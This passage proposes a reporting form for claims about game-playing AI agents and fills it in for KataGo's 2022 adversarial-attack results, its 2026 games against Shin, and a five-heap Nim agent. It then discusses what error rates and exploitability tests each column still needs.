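A short form can show which of these claims a result supports. Each column should describe one version of an agent with one search setting, because changing the network or the number of visits may change the agent's weaknesses. The form below covers the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, KataGo as it played Shin, and Zhou and Riis's five-heap Nim agent. "Blank" means no figure is available for that version and setting.

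| Entry | KataGo, June 2022 | KataGo, July 2026 | Five-heap Nim agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Tromp-Taylor, automatic scoring | Komi of half a point; scoring rules blank | Last counter wins |
| Start | Empty board | Two black stones | 1-3-5-7-9 |
| Visits per move | 4,096 | Blank; 20 seconds on four RTX 3090 cards | 50 |
| Opponents and results | Cyclic adversary: 27 wins, 973 losses | Shin: 1 win, 2 losses | Earlier versions of itself; perfect player blank |
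| Distribution of test positions | Blank | Blank | All 3,840 positions, for the value network |
| Oracle or judge | Final score; no oracle for moves | Final score; no oracle for moves | Nim-sum formula |
| Error rate and its bound | Blank | Blank | Blank with search; about 60% for the policy network alone |
| Attack effort | 2,223 V100 days and 1 million games | Shin's preparation, amount blank; no trained adversary | Blank |

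In one result for the 2022 network, KataGo lost 97.3% of its games against a single opponent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. We can't derive an error rate from this loss rate, because a game can contain one error or many. Lan and colleagues' tests don't provide an error rate either, because they used far less search and counted games rather than positions.

Readers need the attack effort to interpret the results above it. KataGo could have lost almost none of a thousand games against an opponent not trained to attack it. If an attack fails, the form should also list weaknesses that the same method has found in similar agents.

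The July 2026 column supports a claim about ordinary strength but includes no test of deliberate attack. The network may have improved since 2022, so we can't apply that year's result to it, but we also can't assume that the weakness is gone.

The Nim agent has the best oracle, and its blanks on the form take the least computation to fill. To find its exploitability when it moves first, we would only need to test it in positions that can arise after its opening move, which takes the whole heap of 9 and leaves 1-3-5-7. At most 384 positions can follow, so at 50 simulations each, the test would need fewer than 20,000 simulations. When the agent moves second, it starts from a lost position, so its exploitability is zero however badly it plays. The form should therefore include separate results for each side and an error rate over all legal positions.

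Even a perfect result wouldn't make this agent superhuman, because a person who knows the nim-sum formula also plays perfectly.
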